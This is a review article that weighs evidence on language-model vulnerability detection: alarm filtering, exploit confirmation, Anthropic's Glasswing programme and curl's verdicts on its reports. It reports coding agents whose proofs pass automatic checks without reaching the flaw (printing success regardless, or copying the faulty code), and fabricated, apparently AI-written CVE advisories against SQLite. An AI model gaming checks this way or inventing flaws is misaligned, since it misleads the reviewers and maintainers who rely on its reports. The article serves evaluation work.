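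GPT-5's impressive result comes from a small test, OpenVuln. Two projects supplied 29 of the 35 false alarms and none of the real ones, so a model could score well by judging those two projects correctly. The researchers also labelled alarms by comparing them with security fixes, so an alarm about a real but unfixed flaw would count as false.

### Letting the model gather its own evidence

A filter can't recover flaws that the scanner never reported. IRIS, the research system that did poorly with GPT-4 in Li and colleagues' study, therefore uses a model both before and after the scan. The model reads the functions a project uses and suggests additional sources and sinks. CodeQL scans with the longer list, and the model then reviews the routes CodeQL finds.

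*vEcho* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting the model follow function calls, look up how the project handles logins and search the web for security advisories. It also stores lessons from earlier verdicts and, after confirming a flaw, searches the project for similar code. The researchers tested it on CWE-Bench-Java, a set of Java projects with 120 known flaws, after removing names and other details that would let the model look up the answers.

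| System | Known flaws found | Average share of reports counted as false |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL and Coverity, without a model | 29 of 120 | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 judging alarms without tools | 34 of 120 | 86% |
| IRIS with GPT-4 | 55 of 120 | 85% |
| vEcho with GPT-4.1 | 78 of 120 | 60% |

The last column gives the share of reports that counted as false, which Jiang and colleagues call a "false positive rate" in their abstract. They calculated the share for each project and averaged it over the projects where the system reported anything. Any report that didn't involve the known flaw counted as false, including 37 that they had checked and judged real. vEcho's reports were therefore more accurate than the 60% suggests.

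The comparison with IRIS is unreliable because Jiang and colleagues took the IRIS results from its original paper, which used an older model. Their tests of vEcho with parts switched off are more informative, since the model stayed the same. Without its tools and memory, vEcho found 49 flaws, and the average share of false reports rose to 85%. Without the search for similar code, it found 62 flaws and the share fell slightly, to 56%. The investigation of each alarm therefore seems to account for most of the reduction in false reports. But the published results don't separate the flaws vEcho never suspected from those it suspected and then dismissed, so they don't show how many real alarms it dismissed.

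### The real flaws that a filter discards

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured both sides of the trade-off using 433 alarms from the Chinese technology company Tencent, whose own scanner had raised them on its advertising software. Two rounds of reviewers had judged 328 of the alarms false and 105 real. The alarms concerned errors such as dividing by zero, and the reviewers judged whether each bug was real, not whether an attacker could exploit it.

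Du and colleagues report a "false positive rate" of 76%, but this is the share of alarms that were false (328 of 433). They estimate that the share was above 90% before they excluded alarms with missing code or other problems.

The best filter tested was LLM4PFA. It uses static analysis to collect the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the suspected bug, then uses a model to assess whether they can all be true at once.

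| Method and model | False alarms removed | Real bugs discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, Claude Opus 4 | 26% | 17% |
| Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 6% |
| LLM4PFA, Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 12% |
| LLM4PFA, GPT-4o | 98% | 25% |

With Claude Opus 4, LLM4PFA removed about 308 false alarms but also discarded about 13 real bugs. Reviewers at Tencent spend 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm, so this would save them roughly 50 to 100 hours. With GPT-4o, it would remove about a dozen more false alarms but discard about twice as many real bugs, which looks like a bad tradeoff.

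According to Du and colleagues, companies expect a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs. LLM4PFA missed that target with every model it used. Two of the step-by-step prompts met it but left about three quarters of the false alarms in place. The researchers suggest using a filter to replace one of Tencent's two rounds of human review. They also found that a model's explanation cut the time a person needed to review an alarm from about ten minutes to three. Explanations could therefore save much of the work without discarding any alarms automatically, as long as the faster reviews are just as accurate.

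Xiong and Zhang found larger losses of real flaws when models filtered security alarms. Their best filter on the OWASP Benchmark was Claude Sonnet 4 running in SWE-agent, a program that lets a model open files and run commands. Before filtering, 98.3% of the safe cases were flagged by at least one of the four scanners. The filter cut this false positive rate to 6.3%, but it also dismissed 314 of the 1,411 real flaws it judged, or 22%.

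Those losses were concentrated in a few types of flaw. The filter dismissed about 1% of the real SQL injection flaws, but 77% of the cases of weak encryption and 85% of the cases of weak hashing (an outdated way of computing a fingerprint of data). A model can settle an injection alarm by tracing data, but whether a weak hash is dangerous depends on what it is used for. Xiong and Zhang suggest that the model may treat such alarms as advice on good practice, or assume protections that don't exist. A team could reasonably let a filter discard injection alarms and send the cryptographic ones to a person, although the benchmark's short, artificial programs are weak evidence for doing this in a large project.

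The researchers also sampled 50 CodeQL alarms from real Java projects. One person did most of the labeling, which classed 31 alarms as false and 19 as real. The counts below are for models running in OpenHands, another program like SWE-agent. They were calculated from the published percentages, which imply that GPT-5 completed 48 of the 50 cases.

| Model | False alarms removed | Real alarms discarded |
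|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

GPT-5 removed 93% of the false alarms, the highest share of any configuration on these Java alarms. But 12 of the 40 alarms it dismissed were real. A team that never looked at the dismissed alarms would have been better off with either of the other models. Most models in AWS's direct test erred towards suspicion, but this result shows that models don't always do so.

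Claude Sonnet 4 did much better on 50 alarms from C and C++ projects whose flaws developers had repaired after the model's training ended. In SWE-agent, it removed 21 of 22 false alarms and discarded only one of 28 real ones. When it received the same files all at once and couldn't search, it removed only 8 false alarms. However, at least 12 of the false alarms claimed that a variable was never used. A model can check such a claim by searching the project for the variable's name, and the result has little to do with whether an attacker can exploit anything.

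Chen and colleagues tried to reduce both kinds of error with VulnSAGE, which requires the model to cite the relationships in the code that its verdict depends on, such as which object a function receives. A program then checks that those relationships exist. VulnSAGE rejected 89 of 97 alarms labelled false and kept 85 of 90 labelled real. On one subset, the model accepted 4 false alarms with the check and 14 without it.

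### When the scanner's notes are wrong

Models can also make mistakes because a scanner gave them wrong information. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether models notice such errors, using 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, each a vulnerable function and its repaired version. They also wrote a simple analyser that lists the risky operations in a function, the checks that protect each one and any missing checks. Eleven model configurations from four Chinese companies judged functions as "vulnerable" or "safe" in 16,572 audits.

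The main experiment used 187 of the pairs, or 374 functions. Liu and Gao kept the code the same and varied only the notes that came with it, though not every kind of note suited every function:

| Notes shown to the model | Functions |
|---|---|
| None | 374 |
| All of the analyser's notes, all true | 374 |
| Only true notes about the code that the repair changed | 189 |
| Only true notes about other code | 183 |
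| A false assurance that a missing check is present | 83, all vulnerable |
| A false alarm that an existing check is missing | 97, all repaired |

True notes from the analyser barely helped. Showing all of them raised accuracy by two percentage points in both configurations of DeepSeek's smaller model, which could easily be chance. Showing only the notes about the relevant code raised it by four to six points, still within the range of chance. In a preliminary test, the same model had made 337 statements about the structure of short programs without an error, so the notes probably contained information it could already get from the code.

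False assurances hurt the performance of several models. DeepSeek's model without reasoning found 75% of the vulnerable functions when it had true notes about the relevant operations, but 64% when the notes wrongly said that the missing check was there. Liu and Gao then tested seven more models, and four of them lost between 13 and 19 points, with the largest drops in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and sometimes they raised it. DeepSeek's model correctly cleared 67% of the repaired functions when the notes were true and 79% when they were false alarms. Given a false alarm, it typically went to the line in question, found the check and concluded that the note was wrong. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Liu and Gao's explanation is that a note about a missing check prompts the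 model to look for it, while a note that the check is present gives it a reason not to look.

Accuracy alone can hide this effect, because a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable has little room to be pushed further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved the verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes on the same operations:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

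alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

Liu and Gao calculated the first shift on vulnerable functions and the second on repaired ones. If models followed both kinds of false note equally, the two shifts would be the same. Across the seven additional models, the assurance shift was larger by 0.16 on average (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). Liu and Gao had chosen this analysis before running those models, which makes the result more convincing. The pattern did not hold for every model. Kimi K2.6, which flagged nearly everything, barely responded to either kind.

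This is partly good news for an ordinary alarm filter, because models tend to check alarms. The risk is greater when a system also gives the model reassuring information. ZeroFalse, for example, marks steps on the route that may make the input safe, and a model might accept a wrong mark without checking it. The experiment can't show how often that happens in practice, because Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves and the models saw only short functions in isolation. They also tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

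Telling the model to be careful was not a reliable fix. Liu and Gao reworded assurances as claims to verify, which raised accuracy when the assurances were false by 18 points on the functions they had used to choose the wording. On new functions, the gain was 8 points and could have been due to chance.

Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. One call to the model compared each note with the code, and a second call judged the function with the rejected notes marked as contradicted. On 300 new pairs, DeepSeek's model found 66% of the vulnerable functions despite false assurances, up from 54%. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus improved from 78% to 84%, which could be chance.

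The checking step can also make mistakes. When Liu and Gao had DeepSeek's model check notes from the main experiment, it correctly rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. But it also rejected 45% of the true warnings about missing checks, compared with 2% of the true assurances. A filter with the same tendency would discard many real flaws.

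## How many predicted flaws are confirmed when someone tests them?

Researchers can try to trigger each flaw that a model predicts, rather than compare the model's verdicts with labels. In four 2026 projects that did this, between 7% and 76% of the candidate flaws led to a working demonstration. The range is wide partly because the teams chose their candidates differently and counted different things as a demonstration. Another study found that many apparently successful demonstrations never reached the flaw.

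### Suspicions in code that scanners had passed

Pourleyli and colleagues collected 1,355 Python files from three sets of security test code. They excluded the 701 files that either of two scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, had flagged, and gave the other 654 to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. The model reported 394 suspected flaws in 235 of those files.

A second agent, running the same model, then looked up each type of weakness, wrote test programs and ran them in a sealed container. It made five attempts at each suspected flaw, and the researchers counted a flaw as confirmed only if at least three attempts succeeded.

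The agent confirmed 120 of the 394 suspected flaws, or 30%, and found partial evidence for another 20. It failed to trigger the other 254 or couldn't test them properly, so any of them could still be real. If the confirmations are correct, the model's precision was at least 30%, but no human analyst checked them.

In some of the failed tests, the agent may never have run any code. It ran code in the container 1,304 times, or about 3.3 times per suspected flaw. If that count covers all five attempts at each flaw, as the study's token counts do, the agent ran nothing in at least a third of the 1,970 attempts.

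The confirmed flaws were in 83 files, or 12.7% of those that the scanners had passed. This percentage is not an estimate of how many files were exploitable, because the agent never tested the 419 files in which the model had suspected nothing.

The confirmation rate also differed between the three datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Suspected flaws | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedCode | Scenarios for testing how AI agents handle risky code | 315 | 106 (33.7%) |
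| CyberNative | Vulnerable code written by a language model | 42 | 12 (28.6%) |
| SecurityEval | Hand-picked programming tasks, each tied to a weakness type | 37 | 2 (5.4%) |

RedCode accounted for 88% of the confirmed flaws. On the other two sets, the agent confirmed 14 of 79 suspected flaws, or 18%. SecurityEval is probably the closest of the three to ordinary programming, and it had by far the lowest rate. But it had only 37 suspected flaws, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 18%. All three sets concentrate on code with security problems, so the model's precision would probably be lower on ordinary code, where flaws are rarer.

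### Easy to demonstrate, often minor

The differences between types of flaw were even larger. These five types account for 72 of the 120 confirmations:

| Type of flaw | Suspected | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| The program can use up too much memory or processing time | 49 | 27 |
| Random numbers are too predictable for security (two CWE types) | 29 | 29 |
| Stored passwords are protected by a hash that is too quick to compute | 14 | 9 |
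| A file name can lead outside the intended folder | 35 | 7 |

The first two rows make up nearly half of all confirmations. Pourleyli and colleagues note that such flaws are among the easiest to demonstrate and often among the less harmful. For example, a predictable random number is a serious problem in a password-reset link but doesn't matter in a dice game. The agent confirmed none of the suspected cases of code injection, which is usually much more serious, or of unrestricted file uploads or poor input checking.

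Either the model was wrong about the unconfirmed flaws or the tests couldn't reach them. The tests ran in a container without network access, outside services or special privileges, and some flaws depend on all three. The container may also have made other flaws look worse than they are. It had only 256 MB of memory, far less than a typical server, so a program that wastes memory would run out sooner than in real use.

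The model found some types of flaw that neither scanner reported anywhere in the collection. The agent confirmed nine weak password hashes and six missing permission checks. It also confirmed flaws of one of the two random-number types, though the absence of this type from the scanners' reports may be partly a matter of labelling, since Bandit reported the other type, which is very similar.

### When the proposer and the tester share an error

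Excluding the 29 cases of weak random numbers, where the model may only have confirmed its own suspicions, the agent confirmed 91 of 365 suspected flaws, or 25%. A shared blind spot is even harder to detect, because the model won't suspect a kind of flaw it doesn't recognise, so that flaw will never be tested.

*OpenAnt*, a flaw-finding system from the company Knostic, splits the work between two models, but both are versions of Anthropic's Claude. Its developers ran it on eight open-source projects, including WordPress and the encryption library OpenSSL. Each stage reduced the number of functions under suspicion:

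| Stage | Functions left |
|---|---|
| All functions in the eight projects | 64,132 |
| Reachable from outside input, according to static analysis | 2,281 |
| Exposed to an attacker, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | 586 |
| Possibly vulnerable, according to Claude Opus 4 | 376 |
| Still exploitable after Opus 4 reasoned through possible attacks | 190 |
| Reproduced in a test written by Sonnet 4 | 144 |

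In the second-to-last stage, Opus 4 had to reason as an outsider with only a web browser and no administrator password. It also had to show that the attack would harm someone other than the attacker. These requirements ruled out about half of the flagged functions, often because the program cleaned the input or required a login.

The tests then reproduced 144 of the remaining 190 findings (76%). Of the other 46, 24 were inconclusive, 13 did not reproduce, 8 ended in an error and 1 was blocked. Nobody tested the 186 functions that Opus 4 had ruled out, so the number of real flaws among them is unknown. The results also depend heavily on Flowise and n8n, two tools for building automated workflows, which supplied 113 of the 144 reproduced flaws. In OpenSSL, Opus 4 flagged 28 functions and ruled out all but 3, and the tests reproduced 1 of those 3.

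The confirmation rates of 76% in OpenAnt and 30% in the Toronto study are not directly comparable, because OpenAnt tested only findings that had already survived a review. The studies also differed in which types of flaw were easy to confirm. OpenAnt reproduced 16 of 18 flaws involving file paths, compared with 7 of 35 in the Toronto study. For flaws that exhaust a program's resources, it reproduced 2 of 6, compared with 27 of 49. A confirmation rate therefore depends on how a team selects and tests its candidates, as well as on the type of flaw.

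OpenAnt's developers call the 76% "independent validation" of the model's review, which seems too generous. The two models are related, Sonnet 4 wrote both the test and the environment in which it ran, and the container reported whether the attack had worked. If Sonnet 4 misunderstood the flaw, it could build a test that succeeded for the wrong reason.

### Proofs that miss the flaw

*I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that happens. They asked three coding agents to write a program demonstrating each of 20 known flaws in Java projects. An automatic check accepted a program if it ran without an error and printed an agreed success message. The researchers then recorded which lines of the project had run and compared them with the flaw's known location.

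| Model | Proofs accepted, out of 20 | Of these, reached the flawed code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 5 |

The smallest model, gpt-oss-20b, had the most proofs accepted but the fewest that reached the flaw.

In a second set of runs, the researchers gave the agents a route that a scanner had found through the code, and the check also required the program to reach the end of that route. The agents passed in only 64 of 278 runs, but 43 of those 64 proofs (67%) reached the real flaw, compared with 42% without the route. The other 21 missed it partly because a model had chosen the routes and sometimes chose one unrelated to the flaw.

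Across both sets, 116 of 338 runs produced an accepted proof, but only 65 of those proofs reached the flawed code, so the other 44% were invalid. Some of the 65 may also be invalid, because a program can run a flawed line without triggering the flaw. In the first version of their paper, Gezgin and colleagues inspected the accepted proofs by hand and judged 71.5% of them invalid. For the revised version, they inspected only the proofs that had missed the flawed code.

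The proofs were invalid for several reasons. In one case, the model wrote its own copy of a library's faulty code and demonstrated the flaw in the copy, without calling the library. In another, the program printed a success message whether or not its check had passed. A third program produced the expected file by using the project's functions in the ordinary, permitted way. Some errors came from the descriptions of what each proof should achieve, which a model had also written. According to the first version of the paper, a quarter of those descriptions were unrelated to the flaw.

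These agents worked on large projects, where the right code is easier to miss than in the single files of the Toronto study. But Pourleyli and colleagues also used a model to write the tests and judge the results. If 44% of their confirmations were invalid too, the lower limit on their model's precision would fall from 30% to 17%.

A test can also succeed by triggering a flaw different from the one the model predicted. *Ulysses* (2026), a paper on a system for testing web applications, describes its check as "mechanism blind", meaning that it detects the effect of an attack and not the cause, so another flaw with the same effect would pass. This matters little to the software's owner, who has a real problem either way, but a researcher measuring precision would count a wrong prediction as correct. When the Ulysses team tested for a specific known flaw, it required the request that triggered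 the effect to match that flaw. The team also inspected every proof by hand.

*BountyBench* (2025), a benchmark built from flaws that companies had paid outsiders to report, has a stricter rule. A proof must succeed on the flawed version of the software and fail on the repaired one. This would catch a program that always prints a success message or attacks its own copy of the code, because such a program would succeed on both versions. The rule needs a correct repair, so it suits known flaws, but to test a new prediction somebody has to write the repair first.

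### From a triggered fault to an attacker's gain

Even a valid demonstration may show only that a program misbehaves. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts two kinds of proof separately. A proof of vulnerability triggers the fault in an instrumented copy of the software. A proof of exploitability must give an attacker something new in a realistic installation, such as access to a protected file.

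Antiproof also doesn't let the model make the final decision about whether a proof is valid. For most kinds of attack, a small separate program creates a secret code and accepts the proof only if the code turns up where a successful attack would have put it. The model can't pass by printing a success message, and it has practically no chance of guessing the code. The researchers reviewed these checking programs and the test installations by hand. An error in either could still let through false proofs, but there are far fewer programs and installations to review than individual findings.

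The team, from UC Berkeley, scanned 50 widely used projects with a total of 136 million lines of code. The results varied enormously between projects:

| Project | Candidates | Fault triggered | Shown to be exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 projects | 17,574 | 1,212 | 510 |
| OpenBSD (operating system) | 4,118 | 190 | 65 |
| FreeBSD (operating system) | 3,828 | 180 | 3 |
| Linux (operating system kernel) | 466 | 33 | 6 |
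| QEMU (hardware emulator) | 460 | 36 | 0 |
| vLLM (software for running language models) | 251 | 56 | 49 |
| Tomcat (web server) | 98 | 34 | 32 |

The system triggered a fault for 7% of its candidates and proved 3% exploitable. Neither figure measures the precision of a language model's judgement, because the candidates came from detectors, which are ordinary programs that search for patterns in code. Language models wrote the detectors, and the researchers deliberately made them flag too much. The system can also set candidates aside before testing, so a candidate without a proof may never have been tested.

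Flagging so much does help find more of the real flaws. In a separate test on 66 known flaws, Antiproof with GPT-5.5 detected 64. Claude Code and Codex, searching the same projects directly for up to 30 minutes each, found between 37 and 39 on average, depending on the model. Shakevsky and colleagues caution that the results of direct searches depend on the prompt and the budget, so the agents might have found more with longer runs.

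Overall, 42% of the triggered faults led to a proven exploit, but the share was 94% for Tomcat and under 2% for FreeBSD. Some of the FreeBSD faults may be harmless because the operating system's protections block an attack or because only an administrator can trigger them. Others may be exploitable in ways the model failed to find.

OpenAI's work on Linux suggests that the tester's ability and budget make a large difference. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a system that searches the Linux kernel for flaws, tests them and writes repairs. In one run, an unreleased model specialised in security found 948 flaws that would let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) gives the company's counts for the earlier stages:

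| Stage | Flaws | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that the agents identified | 2,308 | 100% |
| Reproduced by running the kernel | 1,724 | 75% |
| Shown to give an ordinary user full control | 948 | 41% |

The agents also produced proofs for 291 flaws that leak information. If these don't overlap with the 948, about 72% of the reproduced flaws gave an attacker one benefit or the other.

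Antiproof proved 6 of 33 triggered Linux faults exploitable (18%), while OpenAI's agents used 55% of the flaws they reproduced to gain full control. The comparison is rough because the two teams searched for different flaws and used different tests. But OpenAI spent $1.2 million on its run and Shakevsky and colleagues spent $76 on theirs, and that difference alone could explain much of the gap. A flaw that isn't proven exploitable in a low-budget test may well be exploitable by someone with a better model and more money.

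OpenAI built the model and reported these figures itself. Security researchers review each exploit and repair before anyone reports the flaw to Linux's maintainers. The agents searched for flaws without starting from a list of known ones. However, Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that a third of the flaws were being publicly discussed, so not all of them were new.

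We can't tell from OpenAI's counts whether severity ratings predicted which of the 1,724 flaws would give an attacker full control. Its reviewers considered each flaw's proposed severity alongside the finished exploit, so their ratings were not predictions.

In February 2001, the developers of sudo, a program that lets chosen users run commands with extra privileges, fixed a bug that could make it crash. *Security impact ratings considered harmful* (2009) reports that the security expert Florian Weimer analysed the bug in detail and called an exploit "highly unlikely". A working exploit that gave full administrator privileges became public that November. This case was chosen to support the paper's argument against relying on such ratings, so it doesn't show how often experts get them wrong.

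## Do the predictions hold up with reviewers, maintainers and attackers?

A laboratory test can show that a flaw is real, but security reviewers, software maintainers and eventually attackers judge for themselves whether it matters. Anthropic has published counts from a programme that uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws. Outside reviewers judged more than nine in ten of the findings they checked to be real. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, judged a similar share of 45 reports to be real but accepted only five as vulnerabilities.

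### Nine in ten real, six in ten serious

In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, the company describes scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The model produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, with Anthropic handling a few cases itself, had reviewed 1,752 of those 6,202. They reproduced each problem and rated its severity again:

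| Reviewers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| False | 165 | 9.4% |

Precision was therefore about 91% if every real bug counts, and 62% if only serious ones do. Neither figure measures how well the model judges code by reading it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct "crash or vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced, and crashes are seen while software runs. Anthropic doesn't publish how many candidates began as crashes, so precision from reading code alone could be lower.

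The definition of "real" is also broad. It includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code isn't normally reachable. Many of the second kind would not be exploitable in a deployed system.

Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This projection is sound only if the reviewed findings were typical of the rest. The figures also don't show how many flaws the model missed, or how many of the 16,817 candidates it rated medium or low were more serious than their ratings.

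By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed these totals on its disclosure dashboard, covering findings of every severity:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Of these, confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
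| Known to have a released fix | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but they reviewed only 17% of all candidates. The 94.2% rate doesn't apply to the 63% of reports that reached maintainers without going through the firms. Some maintainers ask for unreviewed findings, and Anthropic warns that these may contain false positives.

### Duplicates, withdrawals and two counts of fixes

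VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, has followed the programme since it began and is unimpressed. Its post *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed, 419 as withdrawn and either 1,654 or 1,670 as duplicates (the post gives both numbers). VulnCheck finds it odd that Anthropic's "true positive rate" rose from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals far outnumbered fixes.

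The two things are compatible, because neither label means that a finding was false. Anthropic marks an entry as a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. It withdraws an entry when someone else finds the flaw while Anthropic's report is waiting, when it retracts the finding, or when an edit to the details creates a new entry. VulnCheck takes the duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws, which doesn't match these definitions. Anthropic doesn't publish how many of the 419 fall into each group, so some may well be false alarms.

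In November, Anthropic lowered its counts of reported and acknowledged findings, partly because it found that many were duplicates. Maintainers had therefore received more than one report of some bugs, and had to spot the duplicates themselves or wait for Anthropic to notice.

The dashboard's 629 fixes include every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows of a released fix, even if the maintainer never replied. VulnCheck's 217 are the ledger entries marked as fixed. The ledger withholds a flaw's project and identifier, usually until about 45 days after a patch is released, so that users have time to update. A recent fix can therefore raise the dashboard's total before the ledger shows its details.

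This delay probably explains much of the gap, though Anthropic hasn't publicly reconciled the figures. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who tracks the programme, found a similar mismatch in September, with 421 fixes on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) suspected that Anthropic had compiled the ledger with AI and not reviewed it enough. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, which suggests that 217 undercounts the useful findings.

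Neither number is a good measure of precision. VulnCheck compares 217 fixes with 37,966 candidates, which makes the programme look very imprecise, but maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The 629 fixes are 12% of the 5,087 reported findings, and many of the rest are waiting for a volunteer to have time. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic considers patches a late sign of impact, but a more reliable one than its true positive rate.

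Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws listed in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. The model was right about these flaws, but its reports were of little use.

### What curl's maintainers decided

Maintainers know what their software is supposed to do and how people use it, so their verdicts add information that outside firms can't easily supply. In October 2026 Anthropic opened its OSS Scanner, a free service that sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). The curl project signed up and on 5 November received an email disclosing "45 security vulnerabilities". The scanner had rated one medium and 44 low.

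VulnCheck's criticism relies on an early count of curl's verdicts, made when only 34 of the 45 reports had been published. Of those 34, the project had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine undecided. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, gives the final result for all 45 in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
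|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards. Its proposed repair would have introduced the vulnerability that it warned about.

Precision was 91% for real bugs (41 of 45) and 11% for vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". These results contradict Anthropic's 94.2% less than VulnCheck suggests, because Anthropic asks its reviewers whether each finding is a real bug, and the curl reports did almost as well by that standard. But the 11% is closer to the right number for a company deciding what to repair first, which needs to know about exploitable flaws.

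Curl's standard for what counts as a vulnerability is stricter than it used to be. In another post, collected in daniel.haxx.se's *Tag Archives*, Stenberg writes that the maintainers are overloaded and that he intends to decline more reports of problems that don't hurt users. Some of the 36 bugs might have counted as minor vulnerabilities a year earlier. But the stricter standard is unlikely to explain the whole result, because about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports earlier in 2026 turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of the reports discussed here.

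Curl is also unusual because so many people and models have already searched it. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the security company AISLE had found 35 published curl vulnerabilities with its AI tools in about a year, more than anyone else ever had. A model that searches curl after that will mostly find what others overlooked or didn't think worth reporting.

Earlier AI reviews of curl had also produced few confirmed vulnerabilities. In May, Mythos reported five vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one, judged three false and considered the other an ordinary bug. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, mentions a list of 22 issues from an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, who had spent a week on the code in cooperation with OpenAI. The project was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability at the time.

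Even in a project as well searched as curl, an empty report did not mean that no vulnerabilities remained. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that within days AISLE found six vulnerabilities that received CVE numbers. AISLE competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, but Stenberg had posted the empty results before AISLE announced its own.

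Then, on 15 September, an Anthropic employee using the OSS Scanner reported a flaw in curl. The maintainers confirmed it within hours, rated its severity high and brought forward their next release. They had published only two other flaws with that rating since 2021. Anthropic's tools had missed this flaw about three weeks earlier, when they found nothing. The model, instructions or search budget may have changed in between, so the finding doesn't show how much a repeat of the same search would have found.

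### Invented flaws in official records

Curl assigns its own CVE numbers, so its maintainers can keep a bad report out of the register, but most projects can't. In July 2026 a new GitHub account published 55 security advisories, many about the database program SQLite. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) reports that researchers at the software company JFrog judged 54 of them to be complete fabrications. The other described a real bug but included unverified details.

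JFrog's researchers compared six of the SQLite advisories with the source code of the versions they named, built the program and ran each advisory's own test under a tool that detects memory errors. None of the tests triggered a fault. Two advisories described functions that didn't exist in the version they named. One cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has 2,706 lines, and another attributed a fix to a release in which the relevant file hadn't changed.

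All six nevertheless had severity scores between 7.5 and 9.8 out of 10 in official records. Berger describes how this could happen:

1. Anyone can submit a vulnerability and propose a score through MITRE's public form, which doesn't verify who is asking.
2. NIST's National Vulnerability Database used to analyse new entries by hand, but it cut back in February 2024 because there were too many.
3. CISA and other organisations add their own assessments to entries. CISA's agreed with the critical ratings here.
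4. Other databases and commercial scanners copy the result. No step requires anybody to reproduce the bug.

The Linux company Red Hat at first gave one of the invented flaws the maximum score of 10, then lowered the score to 7.6. A company that automatically prioritizes critical flaws would have sent its engineers to look for a problem that didn't exist.

The SQLite developers learned of the entries from outside analysts. Richard Hipp, who leads the project, writes in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026) that MITRE never contacted them. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, told an open-source security mailing list that MITRE appeared to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published its analysis.

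JFrog attributes the advisories to a language model partly because a program for detecting AI-written text flagged them, which is weak evidence about who wrote them. The evidence that they were false is much stronger. Opening the named file was enough to discover most of the errors, without running an attack. A model could also help with that check. The Linux company SUSE told Hipp that it had asked Claude about many of the entries, and Claude concluded that they were fabricated.

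The 54 invented advisories all came from one account, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for AI-written reports in general. Stenberg says invented reports to curl have practically disappeared since spring 2026, even though every report in recent months has involved AI. The newer reports often include a working test, which the maintainers can run before they read the explanation.

### Models tend to rate flaws too highly

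Stenberg still finds AI tools bad at judging whether a bug is a vulnerability and how severe a vulnerability is. He adds that human reporters are bad at both too. Two common scoring systems are meant to make such judgements more consistent. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores each flaw from 0 to 10, based on how hard it is to exploit and how much damage an exploit would do. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a statistical model to estimate how likely attackers are to use a flaw.

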